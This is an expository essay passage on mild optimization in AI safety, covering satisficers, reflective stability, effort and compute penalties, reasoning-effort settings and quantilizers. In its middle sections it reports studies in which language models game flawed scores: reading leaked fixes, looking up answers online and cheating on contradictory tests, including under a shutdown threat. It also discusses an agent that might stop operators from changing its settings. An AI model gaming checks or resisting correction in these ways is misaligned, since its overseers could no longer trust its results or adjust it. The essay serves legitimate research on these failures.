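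Taylor and colleagues also considered generative adversarial training, in which one network makes objects and another tries to tell them from the real examples. The difficulty is that a system may be much better at noticing small differences than at avoiding them. If the first network doesn't have the exact shades of paint used on the original screwdrivers, the second can reject everything it makes. One could compare objects only on their important features, but the method that picks out those features may have blind spots. Taylor and colleagues weren't sure that "conservative concept" was a well-defined category. One definition they suggested was the set of cases that a system considers unambiguously positive.

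Even a perfect conservative concept would cover only the product, not how the agent made it. A concept of "pink car" can rule out a painted toy, but the robot in the pink-car table that builds a maximizer may well end up with an ordinary pink car, plus the maximizer. Conservative concepts reduce the number of bad things that count as success, so they complement mild optimization, which reduces how hard the agent searches for them.

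### Reflective stability

The last policy in the table is the most troublesome, because an agent that follows it stops being the agent its designers analyzed. *Reflective stability*, a LessWrong article, defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if it will only build, or turn itself into, an agent that thinks the same way in that respect. The article uses a satisficer as its example of an agent that fails this condition. A satisficer is reflectively consistent, because it will approve of another satisficer, but it may also approve of a maximizer if it expects the maximizer to do well enough.

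A designer wants an agent's mildness to be stable, but stability makes things worse if it preserves a mistake. An agent that cares only about paperclips is also stable, since it builds only other agents that care only about paperclips.

Armstrong argued in a 2011 post that a satisficer can reach its target extremely easily by becoming a maximizer. For a given utility function, expected utility is at least as high in a world with a maximizer as in a world with a satisficer, unless other agents specifically punish maximizers. So if a satisficer has a complicated strategy that would meet its target, it can rewrite itself as a maximizer and leave the strategy to the new version. This is easier when rewriting is simple and the strategy is not.

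The title overstates the argument, which shows that a satisficer is allowed to change but not that it wants to. A commenter asked why a satisficer that already expected to meet its target would bother to change, and in general it wouldn't have to. But sometimes changing is the only way to reach the target, as another commenter, BruceyB, showed with a game show example.

Sally is a satisficer whose target is an expected nine paperclips. She plays a game that begins with a coin toss, and if she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she turns them down she gets ten. She knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her target. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will hold out for ten, which raises her expected total to nine and meets her target.

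Sally could avoid rewriting herself if she chose a complete strategy before the game and kept to it. Armstrong accepted this but didn't find it reassuring, because she would still behave like a maximizer. That is true in this game, where only one strategy passes the threshold. Another participant noted that when several strategies pass, an agent that plans ahead can still choose among them in its ordinary way.

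Patches tend to create new problems. One patch would require that the agent's expected utility never later fall below the threshold. But an agent that has reached the threshold could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, because its estimate can't fall without new information. Another would build the satisfaction into the utility function, so that, for example, nine or ten paperclips are worth 1 and any other number 0. Such an agent would have no incentive to change its goal, but Armstrong replied that it is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function.

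### Counting delegated optimization

An agent that keeps deciding mildly could still create a powerful optimizer that does not. Yudkowsky imagined a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work, because that takes only a modest effort. Yudkowsky did not want this to count as a mild solution, even if building the AI was easy, because it puts a powerful optimizer in the world. The same applies to an optimizer that arises by accident inside the agent's own computations, a problem with a large literature of its own.

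It is hard to decide which devices should count as optimizers. A thermostat optimizes in the sense that it forces part of the world to a particular temperature. If building a thermostat counts as dangerous optimization, a mild agent can hardly do anything. If it doesn't, many other devices that fall short of a second agent might not count either, and together they could do a great deal of optimization. Yudkowsky also noted that at many points in ordinary reasoning, taking the best option is just as easy as taking a random good one, so an agent could add maximizing steps without building anything.

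He allowed that an agent might build a second AI exactly as mild as itself. That seems reasonable for one AI, but a thousand equally mild AIs working on the same car might not be mild taken together, so a workable rule would need a way to account for their combined optimization.

An agent also can't avoid delegation. Demski and Garrabrant point out that much practical optimization already consists of finding something that can itself search for a solution. They describe an agent that wants to save the world, needs money to do so, and creates a sub-agent that only tries to make money. The sub-agent may propose plans that look profitable but would destroy the world. Making the original agent's goal mild doesn't help unless the sub-agent inherits that mildness, because "make money" has no natural stopping point.

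### The Other-izer problem

In *Other-izing*, Yudkowsky calls the wider problem that of finding an "other-izer", an agent that neither maximizes nor satisfices but follows some other rule. The rule would have to make sense for a machine with limited computing power and be at least reflectively consistent, preferably reflectively stable. Mild optimization also requires that the strength of optimization be adjustable.

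Real agents can't maximize by checking every plan, because there are too many. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. The article considers one more candidate, the meliorizer, which has a current policy and replaces it only when it finds one with a higher expected utility. Much practical engineering works this way, and it doesn't require a complete list of plans.

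A meliorizer is not mild, though. A robot that starts with the brush, at 0.96, will switch to the spray can when it thinks of it, and then to painting spares and locking the owner out. Each switch raises the minimum that the next policy has to beat. A satisficer might keep using the brush forever, but a meliorizer moves toward the extreme end for as long as it finds better policies. It may also replace itself with a maximizer, if that has a higher expected utility than staying a meliorizer.

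| Requirement | Maximizer with a capped utility | Satisficer with a 0.95 threshold | Meliorizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | Yes | Yes, up to the threshold | Yes, if it finds a good plan |
| Excludes extreme plans | No, it favors them | No, it allows them | No, it drifts toward them |
| Has a mildness parameter | No | No, lowering the threshold only adds plans | No |
| Works with limited computation | No | Yes | Yes |
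| Keeps its way of deciding | Yes, it stays a maximizer | No | No |
| Counts delegated optimization | No | No | No |
| Stays mild when it knows every plan | No | No | No |

Of these agents, only the maximizer reliably keeps its decision rule, and that rule is the problem. Quantilizers looked promising to Yudkowsky because their decision rule does not treat becoming a maximizer as an equally good option, though he doubted that they were exactly what anyone wanted.

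### Why Yudkowsky preferred idealized agents to experiments

The usual argument for Yudkowsky's preferred method, unbounded analysis, is given in *Unbounded analysis* on the Alignment Forum and comes from the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess, because no move in a game follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No computer could run it, and Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 47 years later, but Shannon understood, as Poe had not, what kind of work a chess program had to do.

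By this argument, researchers who couldn't write a mild agent even with unlimited computing power are still confused about what mildness is, and faster hardware won't clear that up. The method is also unusually well suited to the requirement that mildness not depend on the agent's ignorance, since an idealized agent can consider every plan.

The method has known weaknesses. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes survive longer. It is also easy to assume away the hard part. A researcher could study self-modification by supposing that an agent simulates its successor exactly, but then the agent has to be larger than its successor, which rules out building something smarter. A researcher could also name the hard part without defining it. For example, "maximize utility minus effort" defines a mild agent only as well as it defines effort. Finally, other unrealistic assumptions, such as an agent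 that knows its environment perfectly, may produce results that don't carry over to real machines. *Unbounded analysis* separates these from the assumption of unlimited computing power.

Part of Yudkowsky's case against experiments was about the algorithms of the time. That part is weaker for a system that can write and launch its own programs, because researchers can look at which programs it launches. An experiment still can't show what the system would do if it were much more capable, and most of the requirements are about that.

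### What has a formal version, and which requirements conflict

The requirement that the agent complete its task is easy to state formally as a minimum expected utility. Quantilizers have a parameter that formally specifies how mild the agent is. The largest body of formal work is on reflective stability. This work is called tiling because the property is meant to repeat from one version of an agent to the next, like tiles on a floor.

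Early work on tiling studied agents that act only on what they can prove, and ran into Löb's theorem. Before such an agent approves a successor that reasons as it does, it would like to know that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. So it can't trust the successor's proofs in general, even if they are sound. Armstrong observed in 2013 that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. More recently, a researcher wrote in the LessWrong thread *Seeking collaborators* that they had lost interest in the logical approach because probabilistic results seemed likely to be strong enough.

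*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results of this probabilistic kind. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the chance, it does not prefer to modify that version. A set of properties tiles if earlier versions trust later ones, even when the available modifications could remove those properties.

Demski and colleagues' first theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once by maximizing expected utility. They pair each self-modifying policy with one that behaves the same outwardly but doesn't self-modify. For instance, a robot that rewires its own circuits is paired with one that pretends to, and then acts as the rewired robot would. If utility depends only on outward behavior, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They found this unsatisfying because a single decision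 settles everything and no earlier agent has to trust a later one. They extended the result to an agent that chooses each action separately, but only by assuming that its choices don't work against each other, which they called "bold and unjustifiable".

These theorems are about maximizers, and there are two reasons to doubt that they would carry over to a mild agent. First, they guarantee only that an agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, which is a weak guarantee for a satisficer. A satisficer that expects to meet its target has no strict preference for becoming a maximizer, but it may become one anyway. Second, the theorems assume that only outward behavior matters. If optimizing too hard counts against an agent, its score depends partly on how it thinks, so two agents that behave identically can have different scores. The requirement to count delegated or internal optimization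 therefore violates an assumption that the stability proof depends on.

The other requirements are still mostly informal. There is no general definition of an extreme plan, no agreed way to add up the optimization done by tools and successors, and no formal test of whether a design depends on ignorance.

Some of the requirements also conflict. Excluding extreme plans may exclude the only plans that complete a hard task. Any real agent has limited computation, but if its mildness depends on that limit, the mildness disappears when someone gives it a faster computer. A designer would need a rule that a weak computer can follow and that still keeps the agent mild on a powerful one.

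Reflective stability can also conflict with a mildness parameter. The parameter is useful only if people can change it, for example by turning it down after a bad result. An agent that is stable about its setting would not change it by itself, as intended, but the same preference might give it a reason to stop its operators from changing it. Demski and colleagues treat this as another question of trust, in which the AI has to be content to let people modify it. They hope tiling theorems will help with this, but write that the theorems have a long way to go before they can offer much practical advice.

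## Measuring and penalizing effort, computation and resources

One way to stop an agent from trying too hard is to penalize effort. This requires a measure of how hard the agent is trying, and in 2016 Taylor and colleagues knew of no good one. They mentioned two metrics for "something like optimization capability", universal intelligence and empowerment, but both describe what an agent can do in general rather than how hard it works on a particular task.

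### Candidate measures

An older attempt comes closer. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring how small a target an agent hits. Rank all possible outcomes by preference and find the share that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. With a reference distribution $Q$ that describes what would happen without any optimizing, the optimization power of an outcome $x$ is

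$$\log_2 \frac{1}{Q(\text{outcomes at least as good as } x)}$$

An outcome that only one in a million would match counts as about 20 bits. In the video game with the glitch, ranked by points, ordinary play counts as 0 bits, skilled play as 3.3 and the glitch as 13.3. A designer would like this result because the harmful behavior gets the most bits.

The number of bits of optimization depends heavily on the choice of $Q$. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a forum review of such measures, allows $Q$ to describe either what happens if the agent doesn't act or what happens if it takes some default action. If a car left alone has a one-in-a-billion chance of turning pink, painting it pink with a brush counts as 30 bits of optimization. If the default is a human painter who succeeds 96% of the time, the same paint job counts as 0.06 bits.

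Measuring optimization in bits also leaves out the stakes. Yudkowsky imagined a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Someone who doesn't know its position and forces it to the right one has exerted one bit of optimization. Several commenters complained that bits don't measure the work involved either. One compared an optimizer that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak among many. If the two end points are equally rare, both optimizers get the same score, though the second seems more powerful. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which he wasn't trying to measure. Another commenter later explained that observers can see power from outside, while effort depends on which search process produced the result. A mild agent needs limits on both power and effort, since an agent can reach an extreme outcome without working hard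 for it.

Yudkowsky regarded his measure of optimization power as an ideal standard and did not expect anyone to calculate exact figures for most real problems. How to measure it in practice remained unsettled. In the 2012 thread *How to measure optimisation power*, someone asked whether a fully defined, agreed measure existed. One participant called Yudkowsky's "of little practical use" and preferred AIQ, a computable test based on universal intelligence.

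Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the definition of universal intelligence in 2007. It grades a policy $\pi$ by its expected reward in every computable environment $\mu$ at once:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu$$

Here $V^\pi_\mu$ is the expected total reward and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count most. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, so AIQ uses a sample of environments. The larger problem for mild optimization is that an agent's universal intelligence stays the same whatever it is doing. A chess champion has the same universal intelligence when playing gently against a child as when trying to win a title. Penalizing universal intelligence would produce a less capable agent, which is not what Taylor and colleagues wanted.

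Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much information an agent's actions can pass to its own later observations. When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations the agent can bring about. A robot that can put itself in any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, even if it never moves. Empowerment does not reflect how much is at stake. In an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agent that can only choose whether to press a button that cuts off power to a million houses has one bit.

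KL divergence from a base distribution is the measure that fits most easily into a formula for making decisions. In a 2013 paper, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun treated deciding as moving from a default distribution $Q$ to a new one $P$, and charged the agent for the distance. Their agent maximizes

$$E_P[U] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

with the divergence in nats. The best $P$ follows the reweighting rule behind the video game table, so β there was an exchange rate between points and the cost of deciding. The player has moved 0.63 bits from its default at β = 1 and 4.3 bits at β = 2, by which point optimization had left the designers worse off. A maximizer that always uses the glitch has moved 13.3 bits.

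This gives designers a scale, and language model training uses penalties of the same form. But the scale measures departure from the default, which is only loosely related to work. Someone drawing plays at random from the default would need about 10,000 tries to find the glitch, while a program that could read the game's code might find it immediately, and the divergence would be the same.

### Charging for energy, time and computation

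Designers could leave optimization undefined and charge for something a meter can read. If $S(\pi)$ is a policy's expected score and $C(\pi)$ its expected cost in energy, time, computation or number of actions, the penalized agent maximizes

$$S(\pi) - \lambda\, C(\pi)$$

where λ is the price of one unit of cost. This deals with the original complaint about the twentieth decimal place. Suppose a pink car is worth 1 and energy costs 0.1 per kilowatt-hour. The robot has painted the car and is 99.9% sure of success. Another inspection would use 0.05 kWh and make it 99.99% sure, so the robot would gain 0.0009 and pay 0.005. It stops. There is also a limit on the whole project, because any plan that uses more than 10 kWh scores worse than doing nothing.

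The limit exists only because the score can't exceed 1. If every additional pink car added another 1 to the score and used 1 kWh, the robot would gain 0.9 on each after the energy penalty and never stop.

With a hard budget, the agent instead maximizes $S(\pi)$ subject to $C(\pi) \le B$, so it can't use more than $B$ even if its score has no upper limit, and nobody has to decide how much energy a successful paint job is worth. But the agent has no reason to leave any of the budget unused. Given 10 kWh, the robot would paint the car with the first one and might use the other nine on inspections and standing guard. Designers could combine a budget with a penalty on resource use, which would at least give the robot a reason to stop early and a limit on what it can use.

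### Cheap plans and careless ones

Both methods fail if the meter misses something. In this example, with invented numbers, energy again costs 0.1 per kWh.

| Plan | Agent's own energy | All energy used | Chance of success | Score, own energy charged | Score, all energy charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: paint the car | 1 kWh | 1 kWh | 95% | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| B: launch another system to do it | 0.1 kWh | 20 kWh | 99.9% | 0.989 | −1.001 |
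| C: lock the owner out, then paint | 1.01 kWh | 1.01 kWh | 96% | 0.859 | 0.859 |

If the penalty covers only the agent's own energy, the agent chooses plan B. Raising the penalty rate makes this worse, because plan A uses ten times as much of the agent's own energy. Plan B leads plan A by 0.049 with no penalty, by 0.139 at a rate of 0.1 and by 0.499 at a rate of 0.5. A hard budget of 0.5 kWh would forbid plan A and allow plan B.

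Penalizing all the energy a plan uses rules out plan B, but someone then has to decide what "all" includes. If the robot orders paint, the factory uses energy to make it. If the launched system runs for ten years, its consumption in the tenth year is hard to predict and easy to leave out. Even counting all the energy would not rule out a system that uses little of it. If the system in plan B needed only 0.3 kWh in total, the plan would score 0.969 and win again.

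In Plan C, the agent locks a door, with no second system and no hidden energy. This takes 0.01 kWh and prevents an interruption that would have spoiled one job in a hundred, so the agent gains 0.01 and loses 0.001 to the penalty. Drastic actions, such as sending a forged email or deleting a backup, often use very little energy. Energy, time and computation track the scale of a plan well enough to rule out filling galaxies with cars, but they are poor guides to whether anyone would object to the plan.

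A penalized agent is still a maximizer. It picks the plan with the highest combined score, so the penalty becomes a second proxy objective, and the agent searches for flaws in it as hard as in the first. If designers penalize the number of actions, the agent gains by packing more into each one. If they penalize processor time, it gains by using someone else's processor, and if they penalize metered electricity, it gains by drawing power from a neighbor's socket.

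Tight limits can also make an agent careless. An agent that has to save energy will cut whatever uses energy without raising its score, including any consideration for other people that the designers forgot to score. If a robot is scored only on how pink it paints a car, it will skip masking the windows and checking that nobody is standing behind the car. A robot with plenty of energy might have masked the windows out of habit, because it learned to paint from people who did.

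### Search depth and displayed intelligence

Limiting computation works well in chess programs. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, there are about 1.5 million possible sequences of four moves, counting both players' moves, and about 1.8 billion sequences of six, though real programs skip most of them. Reducing the search depth weakens the program smoothly. Taylor and colleagues saw this practice as a response to a goal that is hard to write down, namely to challenge the human player but not too much. The limit is safe because no move on the board lets the program increase its search depth, whereas an agent that can rent a server can get more computation.

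Even in chess, a program that evaluates positions better will play better at the same search depth, because much of the work took place before the game began. Yudkowsky made a related point about Deep Blue, whose programmers did their work once while the machine had to search again in every game. A penalty on computation during the task doesn't limit the computation that went into training, so a trained network may immediately recognize a plan that an untrained one would have to search for.

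To get around this, the 2016 agenda suggested penalizing displayed intelligence, meaning how clever the behavior is, regardless of the effort behind it. Taylor and colleagues did not specify a metric, and the agent could reduce the penalty by concealing how clever it is. Human judgment is an unreliable metric too. Yudkowsky noted that people see little intelligence in a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. They would therefore see hardly any intelligence in an agent locking its owner out.

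### Reasoning budgets in language models

Designers now apply both penalties and budgets to real systems, mainly to save money. Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and their developers offer an effort setting that controls how much they write. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to build this setting. Qwen3 has a hard budget, which cuts off the reasoning when the model reaches it. Inkling is trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and each token (a short piece of text) it writes incurs a small penalty. Kimi K3 combines the two methods, with a penalty only for attempts that exceed a budget set for each problem.

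*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form of length penalty. A correct answer of length $l$ earns $1 - \gamma l$, and a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length. If γ is 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.8, but one of 12,000 tokens earns −0.2, which is less than a wrong answer earns. So γ has to be small, and even then adding the penalty often lowers accuracy, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. Some of the variants in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adjust for this. One rewards brevity only when all of the model's attempts at a problem are correct, which is fairly close to how a mild agent should behave, since it should complete the task first and then limit the resources it uses.

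The clearest evidence that models exploit flawed scores less when they reason less comes from Sun and colleagues, who tested eight models at different effort settings, partly on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. In the original version, the history of each project could reveal the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the "xhigh" setting. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most of the internet, the model still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, and its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. These percentages could come from as few as 44 tasks, each run once per setting, but the difference between settings is too large to be due to chance.

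The pattern is weaker across a broader set of tests. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. All six models they compared, which date from 2025, exploited the score more often at high effort than at low effort. However, the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less exploitation. The researchers had expected that more reasoning could have either effect, because it could help a model plan an exploit or give it a chance to reconsider one it would otherwise use on instinct.

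Two of Anthropic's Claude models exploited the scores most often, or tied for most often, with reasoning switched off. An effort setting is therefore not a dependable way to control mildness, because turning it all the way down can undo the gains from turning it partway down. Switching reasoning off may not save effort either. On tasks that it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, averaged 21.5 model calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the run without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. The setting limited the thinking within each call, so the model made more calls to do the same work.

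Penalizing length could also encourage cheating. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that models exploit a loophole when this is easier than solving the problem. The researchers trained models on math problems with the answer disguised as a problem number, then cut off each chain of reasoning at various points and forced the model to answer. Models that relied on the loophole could get the reward after a small part of the chain, while honest ones needed nearly all of it. The cheating models still wrote out plausible reasoning, and its length did not distinguish them from the honest ones. A penalty on visible length would therefore have been about the same for both, even though the cheating models did far less of the work. If the cheating models left out the reasoning they did not need, they would be penalized less than the honest ones.

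A model's explanations can shrink even without a length penalty. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers rewarded a model only for the correct final label, and its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 as it learned to jump straight to the answer. Length penalties help when the exploit makes answers longer. The model in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) had to name the emotions in a video and learned to list a great many, since extra words could only improve its chance of a match. The researchers already knew what this exploit looked like, so they could fix it by penalizing answers with too many emotion words.

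Evidence on carelessness is thinner. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) chained tasks together and found that exploitation was rare in chains of one or two, increased moderately up to four and jumped at five. The paper's explanation is that agents stop checking their own work as the chain gets longer. This would fit the robot that skips the masking, but chain length is only an indirect measure of a tight budget. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, included time pressure in a series of written dilemmas. Across all the kinds of pressure they tested, each step up raised the odds that a model would choose the shortcut by 40%, but the models were only stating what they would do. In a second study, models had to write code for tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, under pressure from repeated failure or a threat of shutdown. Three of the five models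 cheated in 65% to 86% of attempts, but the effect of pressure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. With one added sentence stating that the specification takes priority over the tests, the models did not cheat in any of 280 further attempts.

Sun and colleagues also tried a rule that starts a model at its lowest effort setting and retries at the highest only if an external check rejects the first attempt. Across all eight models and four benchmarks, this succeeded at least as often as always using the highest setting, and it was usually cheaper. On a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%. The rule is attractive for mild optimization because it avoids heavy search on most tasks, but it depends entirely on the check. On Ozer and Nti's contradictory tasks, an honest solution always fails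 one of the tests, so every honest attempt would cause the rule to raise effort to the maximum.

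## Choosing at random among the better options: quantilization

A penalty on effort depends on a measure of effort, and the agent gains from whatever that measure misses. Jessica Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, does not require measuring effort. Its designers supply a base distribution of ordinary behavior and limit how much more likely the agent can be to take any action than it would be under that distribution.

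The limit is a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. Given a base distribution $D$ over actions and the expected utility $U(a)$ of each action $a$, a $q$-quantilizer does the following.

1. It ranks the actions by score, best first.
2. It goes down the ranking, adding up the actions' probabilities under $D$, until the total reaches $q$. If the last action would take the total past $q$, only the part of its probability that fits counts.
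3. It picks one action at random from this group, with chances proportional to the probabilities it counted.

An "action" here can be a single move, a whole plan or a policy. With $q = 1$ the agent imitates $D$. As $q$ approaches 0, it chooses the best-scoring action that has nonzero probability under $D$.

The video game with the glitch shows how the setting works. As before, the glitch scores the most points, and the designers value ordinary play at 1, skilled play at 3 and the glitch at −10.

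| $q$ | Ordinary play | Skilled play | Glitch | Average worth to designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.99 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 2.87 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.70 |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −10 |

The example favors quantilizers, because a 10% cutoff happens to fall exactly between skilled and ordinary play. But it also shows that $q$ does control mildness, since each increase in $q$ makes the glitch less likely, whereas lowering a satisficer's threshold only adds plans it may choose.

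### The 1/q bound

The probabilities counted in step 2 add up to $q$, so dividing them by $q$ turns them into chances. An action never has more counted probability than its full probability under $D$, which means that the quantilizer's distribution $Q_q$ satisfies

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

for every action. Now suppose that each action also has a hidden cost $c(a)$, which is never negative and which the score leaves out. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is

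$$E_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_D[c]$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as following the base distribution would, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much, according to MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper.

The designers only have to believe that the hidden cost of ordinary behavior is low on average. They don't need to know what that cost is or which actions carry it. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who takes an apple at random will almost certainly get a good one without inspecting any, but someone who searches hard for the best apple by a faulty standard may end up with a bad one.

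Designers also use the bound to set $q$. If plans drawn from $D$ turn out on average at most $20 worse than they look, and the designers can accept an expected shortfall of $400, then $q$ should be 20/400, or 5%.

Taylor also proved that no other rule does better with the same information. An adversary who knows the agent's rule can put the cost on whichever actions raise the expected cost most, limited only by the average cost under $D$. If the agent makes some action 100 times as likely as $D$ does, the adversary puts the whole cost on that action, and the expected cost rises 100-fold. Designers who want to guarantee no more than a 100-fold rise must therefore keep every action to at most 100 times its probability under $D$. Under that cap, the agent gets the highest expected score by giving the best action its full allowance, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up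 to 1, which is what a 1% quantilizer does. An agent that sometimes takes an action $D$ rules out has no guarantee, because the adversary can make that action as costly as it likes without changing the average under $D$.

Many systems combine imitation with optimization by adding a reward for being likely under $D$ to the reward for an action's score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, pointed out that this does not give the same protection as quantilization if the agent then always picks the single best action. With a million equally likely actions, always choosing one makes it a million times as likely as it was under $D$. When the actions form a continuum, the possible loss has no limit.

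Randomizing alone doesn't provide the protection either. In the video game, the 10% quantilizer has a KL divergence of 3.3 bits from the base distribution. Exponential reweighting with the same divergence uses the glitch in about 17% of games, compared with 0.1% for the quantilizer. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay low even when one rare action becomes much more likely. A quantilizer limits how many times more likely any action can become.

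The adversary is a pessimistic assumption, and designers who know more about the hidden cost can do better. *Quantilization*, LessWrong's index page on the subject, lists a 2023 question about why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution. Sometimes they should, as in the video game, where discarding the top 0.01% and choosing from the next 9.99% would give skilled play every time. But this works only if the designers already know that the hidden cost lies at the very top and roughly how far down it reaches. If they know only the average cost, the adversary could just as well hide it in the second-best action.

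### Ten disastrous plans among 10,000

Suppose an agent has 10,000 equally likely plans. Ten are disastrous, and because of a flaw in the score, those ten rank highest. A maximizer is certain to pick a disaster. A 1% quantilizer chooses at random among the top 100 plans, so its chance of disaster is 10%. A 10% quantilizer chooses among the top 1,000, so its chance is 1%. An agent that imitates the base distribution has a 0.1% chance. These are the largest chances the bound allows, because the worst case is the one where the disastrous plans rank highest.

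Lowering the setting also improves results. If the harmless plans' scores follow a normal distribution, the top 10% are on average about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the top 1% about 2.7. Moving from 10% to 1% therefore increases the average advantage over a typical plan by about half and makes disaster ten times as likely. Demski and Garrabrant call quantilization risky for this reason. Anyone who lowers the setting sees performance improve, but the growing risk may not show until a sudden failure.

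### When imitating or maximizing has the better guarantee

Taylor's bound assumes that hidden effects are always bad. Ryan Carey examined what happens without this assumption. He split an action's true performance into an explicit reward $U$, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward $I$, which the designers care about but left out. Human demonstrations supply the base distribution, and he called them $k$-adequate if their average implicit reward is at least $-k$. So a teacher may forget to mention a hazard, as long as the teacher's own behavior shows how to avoid it.

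If the implicit reward can be arbitrarily bad but never better than some limit $c$, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. Carey extended Taylor's theorem to show that average performance is then at least

$$E_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

Suppose $c = 0$, $k = 1$, and the demonstrations average 10 points, with the best tenth averaging 30 and the best hundredth 50. Imitation guarantees 9 points. A 10% quantilizer guarantees 20, but a 1% quantilizer guarantees only −50, because its penalty for hidden costs is 100. If the best tenth averaged only 12, the 10% quantilizer would guarantee only 2, and imitation would be the better choice.

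The result changes if no action can be more than $c$ worse than it looks, but some may be much better. A maximizer is then guaranteed at least the highest possible score minus $c$, and an imitator is guaranteed at least the demonstrations' average score minus $k$. The higher of these two guarantees is always the best available, and a quantilizer's is lower.

If the effects that a score misses can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee, because a hidden benefit in the demonstrations can cancel a hidden loss. Suppose a delivery company scores its drivers by parcels delivered. Some drivers stop to check their brakes, which prevents accidents but means they deliver fewer parcels. Others drive fast and cause accidents. The demonstrations look acceptable on average, but the top 10% by parcels contains hardly any of the careful drivers. A quantilizer trained on that 10%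 loses the benefit and keeps the harm, even though all its actions come from the demonstrations.

Ordinary work often has this structure, since the score leaves out much of what careful people do. So the assumption that surprises are only bad is stronger than it looks. It fits a narrow task whose score covers most of what matters much better than an open-ended job in the real world.

### Carey's experiments

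Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments where the agent was rewarded according to a flawed proxy for the intended goal. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewarded forward lean at the ankle, which is associated with good performance in people. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between the two upper-right bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. Carey assumed the designer didn't want this.

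Carey took his base distributions from recordings of people playing: 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 games of Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, he ranked the recordings by proxy reward, kept the top fraction $q$ and trained a neural network to copy them. He compared the quantilizer with a network that copied all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

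The maximizers all scored well on the proxy and badly on true performance. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better in all three environments.

The quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ beat the imitator substantially, but quantilizers with larger $q$ barely improved on the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true for the maximizer baselines but only partly true for the imitation baseline.

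The pattern also conflicts with the theory. Video Pinball is the one environment where the bound applies, because the hidden reward there can only be a penalty. It should therefore have suited quantilizers best, but it didn't. Carey named two sources of error that the theorems don't cover: the quantilizer sees only samples from the base distribution, and a network copies the top fraction only approximately. The samples were few, since the best 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games and the best 1% of the Hopper recordings is 38. Carey ran five random seeds per setting, using small networks and games. The tests show that filtering demonstrations can avoid crude exploits, but they are weak evidence of how a quantilizer would behave with a capable planner.

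### Where a safe base distribution would come from

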